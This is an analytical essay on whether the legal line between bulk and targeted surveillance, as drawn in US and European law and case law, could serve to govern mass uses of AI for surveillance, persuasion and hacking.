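# Mass versus targeted capability as a line for governing dangerous AI uses

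## Bulk and targeted collection in surveillance law

Surveillance law in the United States and much of Europe distinguishes two ways of gathering communications. In targeted collection, an agency picks a person or account beforehand and gathers the data connected with it. In bulk collection, the agency takes in a whole stream of calls, emails or records and searches it afterwards. Governments usually attach stricter conditions to bulk collection because much of the data comes from people the agency has no reason to watch.

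The distinction between bulk and targeted collection might also help govern dangerous uses of artificial intelligence. AI systems can write persuasive messages, break into computers and monitor people, either against one chosen person or against a whole population. A rule could forbid the mass use and leave the targeted use to ordinary law. Part of the appeal is that surveillance lawyers seem to have drawn this line already, though less firmly than one would expect.

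### The American definition and its trouble

In mid-2013 Edward Snowden began disclosing internal documents of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence for the United States from electronic signals such as phone calls, emails and radar. The Obama administration responded on January 17, 2014 with Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28). It defined bulk collection as the authorised collection of large quantities of signals intelligence which, for technical or operational reasons, an agency acquires "without the use of discriminants". A discriminant, more commonly called a selector, is a term that determines what the agency keeps, such as a phone number, an email address or a keyword. The directive gives examples of discriminants but does not define them, and readers have to infer that any collection that is not bulk is targeted.

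The administration also asked the National Research Council whether software could let agencies replace bulk collection with targeted collection. The Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) first objects that PPD-28's definition doesn't fit the plain meaning of "bulk" and "targeted". Under PPD-28, an agency that uses "Syria" as its selector and stores everything that matches is doing targeted collection, even though it stores data on vast numbers of people of no intelligence value. Recording a signal without a selector counts as bulk collection, even if the signal carries only one person's traffic.

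The single-person case is a slightly unfair objection to the directive, which also refers to "large quantities". However, the directive doesn't define "large", and one person's traffic over a year can amount to a great deal of data. The "Syria" case is a stronger objection, because it means that an agency can take its collection out of the bulk category by adding a one-word search term.

Whether collection counts as bulk affects how agencies may use the data. President Biden's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), which replaced part of PPD-28, kept the definition of bulk collection almost word for word. Under the order, agencies must give priority to targeted collection. They may collect in bulk only when targeting cannot reasonably produce the information they need, and they may use bulk data for just six purposes, such as protection against terrorism, espionage and cyberattack. The order permits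 twelve objectives for signals intelligence in general, including some not on the bulk list, such as studying public health risks and political instability abroad. An agency could therefore use data collected with the selector "Syria" to study political instability there, but not if it had collected the same data without a selector. Other parts of the order would still apply, in particular a duty to make collection "as tailored as feasible", and a conscientious lawyer might reject the "Syria" selector on that ground. The protection would then come from the tailoring rule rather than the definition of bulk.

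The year before the order, Machtiger (2021) complained in *Fixing PPD-28* that the directive's treatment of the two terms still allowed massive data collection. The dispute also matters commercially, because more than 3,700 organisations take part in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, an agreement for transfers of personal data to the United States. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, wants the EU's courts to annul it, partly because American agencies can collect in bulk without prior authorisation. He lost in the lower court, and the higher court had not ruled as of November, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

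The Council proposed its own definition, under which collection is bulk if a significant portion of the data collected has no association with current targets, and targeted otherwise. This moves the test from the agency's method to the contents of its database, and the size of the database does not matter. A collection of ten million records is targeted if they all concern known targets, while a collection of five hundred is bulk if most of them concern bystanders. Under this definition, "Syria" counts as bulk, and the single-person line counts as targeted if the person is a target.

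In one of the Council's examples of targeted collection, investigators arrest a terrorist, find an email address on the terrorist's smartphone, and store only the messages to and from that address. Some of the correspondents will turn out to have no intelligence value. Lawyers call this incidental collection, the gathering of data about people who were not the target, and it happens even in an operation this narrow. At the bulk end of the range, an agency might store the email of everyone with an address at a large provider such as AOL. Selectors like "all email with the word 'nuclear' in it" fall between the two. The Council described a continuum with "no bright line" between targeted and bulk collection, and it admitted that the word "significant" makes its own definition imprecise.

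Just Security, an American law and policy site, uses the same feature, a significant portion of data with no link to current targets, to describe the four bulk powers in Britain's surveillance legislation. These are bulk interception, bulk acquisition of communications data, bulk hacking (called "equipment interference" in the statute) and the holding of bulk personal datasets.

The word "target" is a weak point, however. According to the Council's glossary, intelligence agencies use it broadly, and both an associate of a known threat and a computer can be targets. When an agency adds names to its target list, the share of bystanders in its database falls. If it adds enough names, the same records count as targeted collection instead of bulk collection.

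The British parliament has debated "thematic" hacking warrants, which count as targeted but can cover a group or an activity instead of a particular person or device. Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Bill* (2016), a record of a House of Lords debate, reports that David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, thought the thematic power as drafted was in practice another route to bulk hacking, with fewer safeguards. Unlike bulk hacking, it was available to the police as well as the intelligence agencies, and it required neither a link to national security nor a focus overseas.

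### Five stages, and a limit at any of them

Some of the confusion comes from inconsistent terminology. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, in their *Structured Description of the Stages of Security and Intelligence Work* (2016), complained that studies on both sides of the Atlantic had used different terms for the same activity and the same term for different activities. In the United States, NSA analysts searched a database of domestic phone records for several years without the authority they needed, because the agency and the supervising court understood the word "archive" differently. Tracing what happens to the data, without relying on these labels, makes the subject easier to understand.

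The Council's model has five steps. An agency first *extracts* data by tapping a source, such as a fibre-optic cable between two routers, and decoding the signal into separate messages or calls. Modern networks mix many people's traffic on one channel, so a machine has to inspect every item that passes, even if it then discards most of them. Next the agency *filters* the items, keeping those that match a selector. The selector can be as narrow as calls from one American number to Somalia, or as wide as every call from France to Yemen or every search-engine query that contains "sarin". If there is no selector, the agency keeps everything. It then *stores* what remains in a government database. An analyst *queries* the database, usually starting from one suspicious identifier and looking for who has been in touch with it. Finally the agency *disseminates* the findings to other analysts and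 policy makers.

Laws have intervened at each of these points. A rule at the extraction stage can govern which cables an agency taps. Under the British regime reviewed by the European Court of Human Rights in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), warrants named no person, and the agencies had to pick the cables most likely to carry foreign communications of intelligence interest. A rule at the filter stage can require narrow selectors. For storage, Executive Order 14086 forbids agencies to keep foreigners' personal information longer than they could keep comparable information about Americans. Limits on queries can be strict even when collection is vast. The NSA held domestic phone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, but in 2012 fewer than 300 identifiers met the standard of suspicion that allowed an analyst to start a search from them. At the dissemination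 stage, the NSA normally hides Americans' names in its reports until a reader asks for a name and gives a valid reason.

People disagree about where in this sequence the intrusion begins. In the Council's usage, an agency has "collected" data only once it stores them, and everything before that is a fleeting technical process. The Council presented this as a technical choice that implied no view on privacy, and it noted that some people regard the first capture of a signal as the violation, whatever happens next. The British government argued in Strasbourg that no meaningful interference occurs until someone selects a communication for examination. The Court held instead that the right to private life applies from the initial interception, although interception followed by immediate discarding is not a particularly significant interference. It found that the interference grows from stage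 to stage, and that the need for safeguards is highest when an analyst examines what a particular person wrote.

The Court derived its requirement of "end-to-end safeguards" from this. The state must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, a body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset, and the operation must be subject to independent supervision and later review. The Court did not require reasonable suspicion of a particular person, the usual test for a wiretap, because agencies use bulk interception largely to find threats they do not yet know about. It still found the British regime inadequate because a minister had authorised the warrants, the applications had not listed even the categories of selectors, and agencies did not need prior approval to use a selector tied to an identifiable individual.

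That last fault shows that agencies also target individuals within bulk interception, by searching traffic they have already collected in bulk for a person's email address. The Council similarly observed that bulk and targeted collection play complementary roles in American practice, and that a sharp line between them misdescribes the work. Whether an operation counts as mass surveillance therefore often depends on which stage is being described. An AI company or regulator that borrows the distinction will also have to specify the stage to which it applies.

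### Three meanings of "mass"

Even when discussing the same stage of surveillance, people who object to "mass" surveillance may be objecting to the number of people affected, the absence of prior suspicion (the agency had no reason to look at these people in particular), or the absence of selection (the agency takes whatever comes without choosing anything before it acts). PPD-28 depends almost entirely on selection. The Council's definition comes closer to suspicion, since a target is supposed to be someone who may be a threat. Neither makes the number of people decisive, which is odd, since that is probably what most people take "mass" to mean.

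The three senses of "mass" usually coincide, and when they do there is no need to distinguish them. The table lists ordinary cases alongside invented ones that are mass in some senses but not others. A "yes" means the case is mass in that sense.

| Case | Many people? | No prior suspicion? | No selection? | PPD-28 | The Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency stores the email of one suspect | No | No | No | Targeted | Targeted |
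| An analyst pulls the call records of a former partner | No | Yes | No | Targeted | Depends on who counts as a target |
| An agency records a suspect's private line with no selector | No | No | Yes | Bulk | Targeted |
| An agency stores the email of 50,000 people, each under separate investigation | Yes | No | No | Targeted | Targeted |
| An agency stores everything that matches "Syria" | Yes | Yes | No | Targeted | Bulk |
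| An agency stores all the traffic on a cable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bulk | Bulk |
| A program takes a roll of a million voters, looks up each one and writes a file on each | Yes | Yes | No | Targeted | Targeted, if a name on the roll makes a target |

The example of the former partner shows that targeted surveillance isn't necessarily justified. Each of the 50,000 investigations might be lawful, but a country where the state reads the mail of 50,000 people would still be a different sort of country from one where it reads the mail of fifty.

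The voter roll is the most important case for AI. It is an example of individually tailored use at scale, in which one automated operation carries out many separate acts, each fitted to one person or system. Its three answers are the same as for "Syria", but the selection differs. The "Syria" store rests on one crude choice that sweeps in bystanders, and the Council could classify it as bulk by counting them. Everyone in the voter database is someone the program set out to study by name, so the share of data about bystanders may be close to zero. This is a clear example of targeted collection by PPD-28's test, and quite possibly by the Council's.

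This is understandable, because both definitions date from a time when examining individuals took a lot of staff time. The Council remarked that agencies narrow their collection partly to obey the rules and partly because their resources are limited. The Strasbourg judgment illustrates the second reason. A British analyst who added a selector had to pick a justification from a drop-down menu and explain in writing why the search was necessary and proportionate. At five minutes each, a million of these forms would take one person about forty working years, so nobody needed a rule against a million targeted searches. A language model could complete the forms in an afternoon, presumably with well-written explanations.

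The same structure can appear outside surveillance. A program that writes a different persuasive message to each voter selects as it runs, and so does one that probes a million computers and tailors its attack to each.

### Capability limits and use limits

Both bulk and targeted collection can be subject to capability limits or use limits. A capability limit restricts what a system can do, regardless of who uses it or why, while a use limit restricts what people may do with a system or with data they already hold. A country imposes a capability limit if it forbids its agencies to tap cables, or requires them to filter so tightly that the bulk database is never created. The six permitted purposes in Executive Order 14086 are a use limit, because the database exists and agencies could run any query on it, but the law permits only some queries.

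Under a limit on collection, investigators may be unable to find out whom a new suspect called last year, because the agency never gathered the data. This is largely why the Council concluded that no software can fully replace bulk collection and turned its attention to automatic controls on queries. A limit on use keeps the data available to investigators, but also to whoever rewrites the limit. Under the 2022 order, the President may add to the six purposes and may keep the addition secret after determining that publishing it would endanger national security.

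For cables and databases, it is fairly clear what a capability limit aimed at mass collection would remove. Tapping an international cable takes different equipment and a different scale of investment from intercepting one suspect's phone, so a state can give up the first and keep the second. Individually tailored use at scale cannot be separated this way, because the same program can write a file on one voter or on a million. A capability limit would have to remove the ability to write even one file, including in legitimate cases, or else build a cap on numbers into the system. A use limit could in principle distinguish a police inquiry from a political one, but someone would have to be able to see what the system was doing and for whom.

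## The case for drawing the line at mass use

The most ambitious argument for drawing the line at mass use is that mass surveillance is wrong because of its scale, even if the state could justify each act of surveillance on its own. People who make this argument usually start by pointing out that the cost of staff used to limit what the state could do, even without any law.

### What it costs to follow someone

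In *US v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a case in which police attached a GPS tracker to the Jeep of Antoine Jones, a suspected cocaine trafficker, and followed it for four weeks without a valid warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so whether American police need a warrant normally depends on whether their actions count as a search. All nine justices agreed that the police had searched, but the majority ruled narrowly that attaching the device was a trespass on Jones's property. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought the attachment was trivial and objected instead to the four weeks of tracking. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Constant monitoring for a month would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft,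 and only an unusually important case could have justified the expense.

Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the costs in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and assumed that covert pursuit takes five agents, so that one is in position whichever way the target turns. A car adds about $5 an hour. With a radio beeper, the technology of the 1980s, two agents still have to drive within a few miles of the target. A GPS tracker takes four hours of agents' time to fit and remove, and requires a $40 monthly subscription. Phone companies charge a fee for reporting where a phone is. The estimates exclude the cost of equipment and of studying the results.

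The table gives their figures for following one person around the clock for 28 days, and multiplies them by 1,000.

| Method | Per hour, one person | 28 days, one person | 28 days, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 | $184.8 million |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 | $168 million |
| Two agents in a car with a beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 | $70.8 million |
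| Two agents in a car with a fake phone mast ("Stingray") | $105 | $70,560 | $70.6 million |
| Two agents in a car, no device | $105 | $70,560 | $70.6 million |
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 | $33.6 million |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $2,800 | $2.8 million |
| Phone location from AT&T | $1.19 | $800 | $800,000 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 | $240,000 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $0.04 | $30 | $30,000 |

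Assigning five agents to each of 1,000 people for four weeks (672 hours) takes 3.36 million hours of work. An FBI agent works about 200 hours in that time, so the job would take 16,800 agents, and in 2013 the FBI had 13,785. GPS trackers reduce the work to 4,000 hours, or twenty agents. The FBI already had 3,000 trackers in use when the Court decided *Jones*.

These prices are more than a decade old. Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read number plates, scans twenty billion vehicles a month into a searchable national database, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*.

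Bankston and Soltani concluded that the law should replace the protection that high costs used to provide. They would treat the use of a new technique as a search if it costs a tenth or less of what the old one did. Under this test, using a beeper would not be a search, because following someone with five cars costs only about 2.6 times as much, but using a GPS tracker would be, because a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as the tracker. They admitted that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

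A more serious difficulty is that their rule depends on the price per person and not on the number of people, so it applies equally to a tracker on a single suspect's car. They pointed out that mass tracking would always fail the test, because the cost per person approaches zero. But the remedy is a warrant requirement, which does not cap the number of warrants. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) comes closer to governing scale itself. It proposes a limit on how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period, which is roughly the limit that the expense of paying officers used to impose.

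One objection is that cheaper policing is a good thing. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), a case about police using a beeper to follow a car, the Supreme Court declined to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. But it also said that "different constitutional principles" might apply if "dragnet-type" methods made it possible to watch any citizen around the clock. Bankston and Soltani also welcome efficiency, and object only to sudden, large increases in police power that come without new legal constraints.

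### When harmless records add up

Records that are harmless one by one can become intrusive in combination, an idea lawyers call the mosaic theory. For example, a record of where someone parked on one day reveals very little, but a month of such records can reveal their doctor, church, lover and union meetings. Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on this theory in a separate opinion in *Jones*. She would have asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their politics, religion and sexual habits more or less at will.

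The Court took up much of this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had, without a warrant, ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of location records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter. The records located his phone about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining them was a search because they gave police "an intimate window into a person's life."

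Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies the theory to AI. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, he wrote that powerful AI can automatically combine scattered, innocuous data into a full picture of anyone's life, and can do so on a massive scale.

Amodei's version combines the mosaic theory, which concerns many records about one person, with mass surveillance, which concerns many people. The court cases kept these apart, since Jones and Carpenter were both known suspects whom the police had targeted. On its own, the mosaic theory is an argument against compiling detailed files on individuals, but not against keeping a sparse record on everyone.

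The other main reason for the ruling in *Carpenter* is that phone companies log every customer, so the power to track "runs against everyone" and reaches back in time. Police using a GPS tracker have to decide in advance whom to follow, but with phone records they can decide afterwards, because the company has in effect been following everybody.

### A warrant for everyone near a bank

The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), because the police had no suspect. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security footage suggested that he had been talking on a mobile phone. The police served Google with a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone in a given area at a given time. At the time, Google's Location History service logged users' positions about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and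 over 500 million people had switched it on.

Google first produced anonymous records for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police narrowed the list to nine, and Google gave them two hours of those users' movements, inside and outside the circle. Google then named three people, including Okello Chatrie. Google received its first warrant of this kind in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

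On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices held that the police had carried out a search. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, answered that two hours can be enough to reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She added that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on whether an intrusion "goes too far." The short period also made little difference, since the police could pick it from a database that held everything. In her view this gave the government "a virtual panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result because he considered the location history Chatrie's own property.

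The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid. A warrant requires probable cause, which is a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime, and must describe specifically what the police may search. Chatrie compares the first step to a general warrant, the open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to abolish. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that filed a brief in the case, objects that judges often find only that a crime probably happened at a certain place and time, which is no reason to suspect any particular person who was there. The government replies that the warrant specified which records it wanted, and that there was good reason to think Google's database would help solve the crime.

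The Court left this dispute to the federal appeals court for the region. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled the second and third steps unlawful because the officers chose whom to examine more closely without asking a judge. The officers first requested the fuller data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that it therefore remains unclear whether anyone can write a valid geofence warrant. Since July 2025, Google has kept location histories on users' own phones and says it can no longer answer such warrants, but many other apps still collect the data. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects disputes over similar searches that start without a suspect, such as a request for everyone who typed a certain phrase into a search engine. State courts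 already disagree about such requests, with Colorado's highest court requiring a warrant and Pennsylvania's not requiring one.

Supporters of a line at mass use can draw on the Court's reasoning in *Chatrie*, but not on its rule. The Court's reasoning is about mass surveillance, since the danger lies in a database that covers everyone, but its rule protects two hours of one person's data just as it protects a million people's. The search that led to the ruling affected only 19 people, and it was mass only in the sense that the police had no prior reason to suspect any of them.

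### The effect on people nobody suspects

Another reason to draw the line at mass use is its effect on bystanders. In the second step of the *Chatrie* search, the data on three of the nine phones showed trips to or from sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital. Even if every officer behaved properly, the police learned this about people who had merely been near a bank. Targeted surveillance also exposes bystanders through incidental collection, but as a side effect of watching somebody who has given grounds for suspicion.

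Surveillance may also discourage people from lawful speech and reading, which lawyers call a chilling effect. American courts long regarded this as speculation. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* argues that the Snowden disclosures changed this by letting researchers compare behaviour before and after them. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by about 20% after the disclosures and stayed lower. Readers may have lost interest for other reasons, but Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker (2017) compared Google searches for sensitive and neutral terms in 41 countries and also found a fall in the sensitive ones.

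Randomised experiments avoid this problem. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 827 Swiss internet users for six weeks. At each of 19 prompts, participants read a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic such as online dating or health apps. Each time, they had a 70% chance of being randomly assigned a version about the tracking of people's data. The same person's comfort with sharing an opinion online was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale after the tracking version than after the other version. The odds of being comfortable searching for information on the topic were 13% lower, and the odds of being willing to answer a personal question were 23% lower.

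These effects are small, and a feeling of being watched may not have caused them. The tracking versions raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a similar scale, much less than the fall in comfort with sharing opinions. The articles also differed in other ways. On one topic, the control group read about new abortion bans, while the treatment group read about women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared the data could be used against them. The effects also did not clearly accumulate. People who happened to receive more of the tracking articles over the six weeks were somewhat less comfortable searching, but not detectably less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing personal information.

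Evidence from a more repressive country is closer to what people fear. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Reminding a random group that the government might be able to see their online activity lowered the response rate to politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who used foreign media and 0.9 among the rest, so the reminder mostly silenced the better informed. Assuring people that encryption protected their answers had no detectable effect, which suggests that promising restraint may not undo a chill.

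Other studies have found less. Festic and colleagues list an experiment on 500 Austrian students in which teaching them about data collection did not change their behaviour, and a survey in Hong Kong that found no direct effect of the national security law on political expression. On balance, surveillance probably chills some lawful speech, by a few per cent where researchers have measured it under controlled conditions.

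It is harder to show that *mass* surveillance in particular causes the chilling effect. The experiments test whether people react to the thought of being watched, but none compares watching everyone with watching a few. A secret program chills nobody until someone reveals it, even if it covers the whole country. The well-publicised arrest of ten dissidents might quieten a city, and Karpa cites earlier research on autocracies in which targeted repression deters groups much larger than those targeted.

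*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares regions of East Germany where the Stasi, the secret police, employed different numbers of spies. To separate the effect of spying from other regional differences, it compares places on either side of administrative borders. Areas with more spies had lower trust in other people and in institutions, and the difference persisted after reunification. This is the best evidence that the amount of surveillance matters. The East German case also limits the argument from cost, because the state was willing to pay for mass surveillance by human informers.

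The last reason concerns power, and it would hold even if nobody felt watched. Sotomayor observed in *Jones* that limited resources and public hostility ordinarily restrain the police, and that GPS tracking avoids both limits because it is cheap and secret. A government that needs 16,800 agents to follow its critics must find that many willing people, any of whom might refuse, leak or later testify. Twenty agents are much easier to choose for their loyalty, and a program without agents has nobody to leak out of conscience. This is probably the strongest reason to worry about scale with AI, since it doesn't depend on the small effects found in surveys. It does assume that the old staff were a check on the government, though the Stasi seems to have found plenty of willing people.

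### Is a thousand times worse also different?

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that scale is a separate wrong. On this view, if one officer may lawfully follow one car, following a thousand cars is just a thousand lawful acts. Justice Antonin Scalia noted in *Jones* that under the Court's precedents even a large team could probably watch a car on public roads for four weeks without a warrant. In *Chatrie*, Gorsuch asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should invade a man's privacy when an officer tailing him for as long would not.

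One answer is that repetition changes the standard people use to judge each act. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law relies on social norms to decide what counts as a violation, while people get used to being observed. If the law ignores every small intrusion, such as a new doorbell camera, each one makes the next seem more normal, until an intrusion that would once have been shocking no longer violates any norm. This is plausible, but it is an argument against ignoring small intrusions, and it applies whether the state intrudes on one person or millions.

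A better answer is that some questions can be answered only from a record that covers everyone, and not from one suspect's file, such as who was near the bank, who attended the rally, or who has started meeting whom. A record of 1,000 people's movements contains 499,500 pairs of people who might have met, and doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The information therefore grows faster than the number of intrusions, and the critic's sum leaves out this extra information. But this answer applies only when the records are combined, and a thousand fraudulent emails to strangers may do no more harm than the same number of separate frauds.

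The other common objection is that the mosaic theory never identifies the point at which a search begins. Alito said only that the tracking of Jones became a search sometime before the four-week mark. Scalia asked what this implied for two days of watching a suspected dealer in stolen electronics, or six months of watching a suspected terrorist. *Chatrie* has a longer list of such questions. If officers could get six hours of data without a warrant, could an officer ask for 6 a.m. to noon, and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would a federal and a state investigation of the same crime get six hours each?

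The Court avoided these puzzles by protecting any amount of location data. A rule against mass use can't do the same, because it has to exempt smaller-scale use. Somebody must choose the threshold, and no principle justifies choosing 10,000 people over 9,000. That is a problem for judges, who have to derive their rulings from the Constitution, but legislatures routinely choose such numbers when they set speed limits and voting ages. Alito himself thought a legislature was better placed to draw detailed lines here.

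A legislature would still have to deal with structuring, which means splitting one large activity into parts that each stay below the limit. An officer could stop at the limit and come back later to continue. If the law capped the number of people watched, two agencies could each take half of the list.

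## The case for allowing bulk capability and controlling its use

A legislature that doubts it can define or enforce a cap on scale can instead let the state collect data in bulk and regulate how officials use it. Supporters of this approach usually accept that mass collection is dangerous, but they think that giving it up would sometimes lead to deaths, and that strict controls on access can remove most of the danger.

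### Questions about the past

The National Research Council concluded that no software can fully replace bulk collection, because investigators sometimes need to know what a suspect did before they suspected him. If they enter a new suspect's number as a selector, they get only his calls from then on. Records of his earlier calls exist only if somebody stored them at the time, before anyone had a reason to be interested in him. An agency that wants to be sure of having every future suspect's history has to store nearly everyone's.

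The Council looked for ways around this. Agencies can search what they kept on earlier targets, which helps if the new suspect was in touch with one of them. Phone companies also hold records, but they may delete them too early or hand them over too slowly. If the suspect keeps making similar calls, quickly adding his number to the filters may be enough, but this doesn't help when the event happened only once or an attack is imminent. Agencies could also build profiles of likely future targets and collect data on people who fit them, though the Council warned that this would raise its own privacy problems.

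The Council claimed only that agencies would lose some information if they gave up bulk collection. It left policy makers to decide whether bulk collection was worth the loss of privacy.

The argument applies to only some uses of AI, because it depends on lost records being impossible to recreate. It is a reason to keep data that an AI system might search, but not to allow mass persuasion, since a government that gives up the ability to send a million individually tailored messages can rebuild it later.

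### Anderson's review of the British powers

The Council found that the agencies' examples did little to help it identify alternatives, and it relied mainly on general principles. Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, relied much more on examples. The British government had asked him to examine the operational case for the four bulk powers while Parliament was debating them. His team consisted of a former GCHQ director of technology, a former intelligence director of the National Crime Agency, and a barrister experienced in challenging secret evidence. They studied about 60 cases, questioned about 85 officials, and checked what they heard against intelligence reports written at the time. They also asked for internal documents on how useful the powers were, including any that undermined the agencies' claims. For each case, they considered whether a less intrusive method could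 have produced the same result.

| Power | Anderson's finding | Use at the time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Vital | Contributed to just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports | Locating hostages in Afghanistan within 72 hours of their abduction |
| Bulk acquisition of communications data from phone and internet companies | Crucial in several fields, including counter-terrorism | MI5 made 20,042 applications to see the data in 2015 | Learning about the people behind the 2007 attack on Glasgow airport |
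| Bulk hacking | A case in principle, not yet proven | Never used | Hypothetical cases, and two narrower operations in Syria |
| Bulk personal datasets, such as an electoral roll | Of great utility | About 80% of MI6's operational staff had access | Picking out one extremist from a pool of some 27,000 people |

In the Afghan case, records of communications revealed where the hostages were, and the content of intercepted messages showed that their lives were in immediate danger. Soldiers then rescued them. Anderson thought it highly likely that at least one hostage would otherwise have died. After attacks in France, GCHQ used bulk interception to sort through 1,600 leads, which would have taken much longer through separate requests to foreign companies. GCHQ also told Anderson that 95% of the cyberattacks on Britain that the agencies detected in the first half of 2016 were discovered only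 through data from bulk interception.

Anderson argues that searching bulk data can intrude less than targeted surveillance. In one case, MI5 needed to monitor terrorists who met in a place that other people also used. Watching the place would have meant watching those people too, so MI5 searched stored communications data instead. A quick search can also rule out an innocent person before anyone taps their phone. However, this comparison leaves out the intrusion of storing everyone's data beforehand.

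The review is also limited as evidence because the agencies selected the cases and had made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception failed. Anderson got the impression that they considered its usefulness too obvious to need measuring. His cases therefore show that the powers sometimes work, but not how often. MI6 said its work would be slower and riskier without bulk datasets, but didn't claim it would be impossible.

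Liberty (2021), a British civil liberties organisation, objects that the review did not conclude whether the powers were necessary. It adds that reviewers needed security clearance, which can take six months, and that this largely limited the choice to people with ties to the state. Anderson did consider alternatives, but he avoided the word "necessary" because it might imply a judgment on whether the benefits justified the intrusion, and the government had left that judgment to Parliament. He wrote that automatically legalising every intrusive power that works would lead to a police state.

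### An American programme with little to show

The main evidence on the other side comes from the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members can see classified material. In January 2014 it reported on the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records. The Board wrote, in the passage Anderson reproduces, that it had found no threat to the United States in which the programme made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation." In seven years the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorist suspect, who was not planning an attack. Otherwise, it mostly produced more leads on known suspects, largely duplicating the FBI's work, or reassured officials that a foreign plot had no American connection.

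Anderson accepted this finding but denied that it applied to Britain. The NSA's database covered only phone calls, without location data, and officials said in 2014 that it held less than a third of American call records. British agencies could also collect data on emails and texts. NSA analysts could use the records only to trace the contacts of the few hundred numbers that met the standard of suspicion. British analysts could run more complex searches and didn't need that suspicion. In 2015, GCHQ found 141,251 phone numbers or other identifiers in the British data that contributed directly to an intelligence report.

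This is a good reply, but it raises a problem for anyone who wants to allow bulk collection under strict controls. The American programme controlled queries more strictly than the British one and produced very little, while the British programme produced much more. The programmes differed in too many ways to show that the controls were responsible. Still, it would be a mistake to cite British results as the benefit of bulk collection and American rules as the safeguard, since no agency had both.

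The Board was much more positive about another programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which collects the communications of chosen foreigners abroad. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on it. Anderson regarded it as very similar to the part of British bulk interception that picks out messages by email address or phone number. But the Board thought the good results unsurprising because the NSA chose its targets individually, so the programme's success could equally support the case for targeted collection.

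William Binney, a former technical director of the NSA, went further than the Board and argued that bulk collection makes agencies less effective because it gives analysts too much to read. Anderson's team saw no sign of this at GCHQ, which discards much of the traffic automatically. Binney's objection is probably weaker now that software can do more of the reading.

### What the law requires

The European Court of Human Rights adopted the same general approach in *Big Brother Watch*. It held that the right to private life does not prohibit bulk interception against serious external threats. States have wide discretion over whether to use it but less over how to run it, because they must have safeguards at every stage. Britain failed this test mainly because a minister approved the warrants and nobody checked the selectors beforehand. The Court also criticised the certificates meant to limit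 what analysts could read, some of which were as broad as "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

Other parts of the British system passed. An independent commissioner's staff inspected 970 warrants in 2016, equivalent to 61% of those in force at the end of the year. Anyone who suspected they were under surveillance could complain to a tribunal without first proving it, and the tribunal could order the agencies to destroy data.

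The European Court of Human Rights judges such a system as a whole, so a strong safeguard can partly make up for a weak one. In a separate opinion, one of its judges objected that this approach makes no single safeguard mandatory, despite the Court's stern language, and that zealous secret services would take advantage. The objection seems fair, but an agency could satisfy every item on a fixed list of safeguards and still run a bad system.

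The judgment concerned an older law. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister still issues the warrant for a bulk power, but a senior judge serving as a judicial commissioner must normally approve it before it takes effect. This "double lock" supplies the independent authorisation that the Court found missing. Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, attributes it to a panel of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, which built on his proposal for judicial approval.

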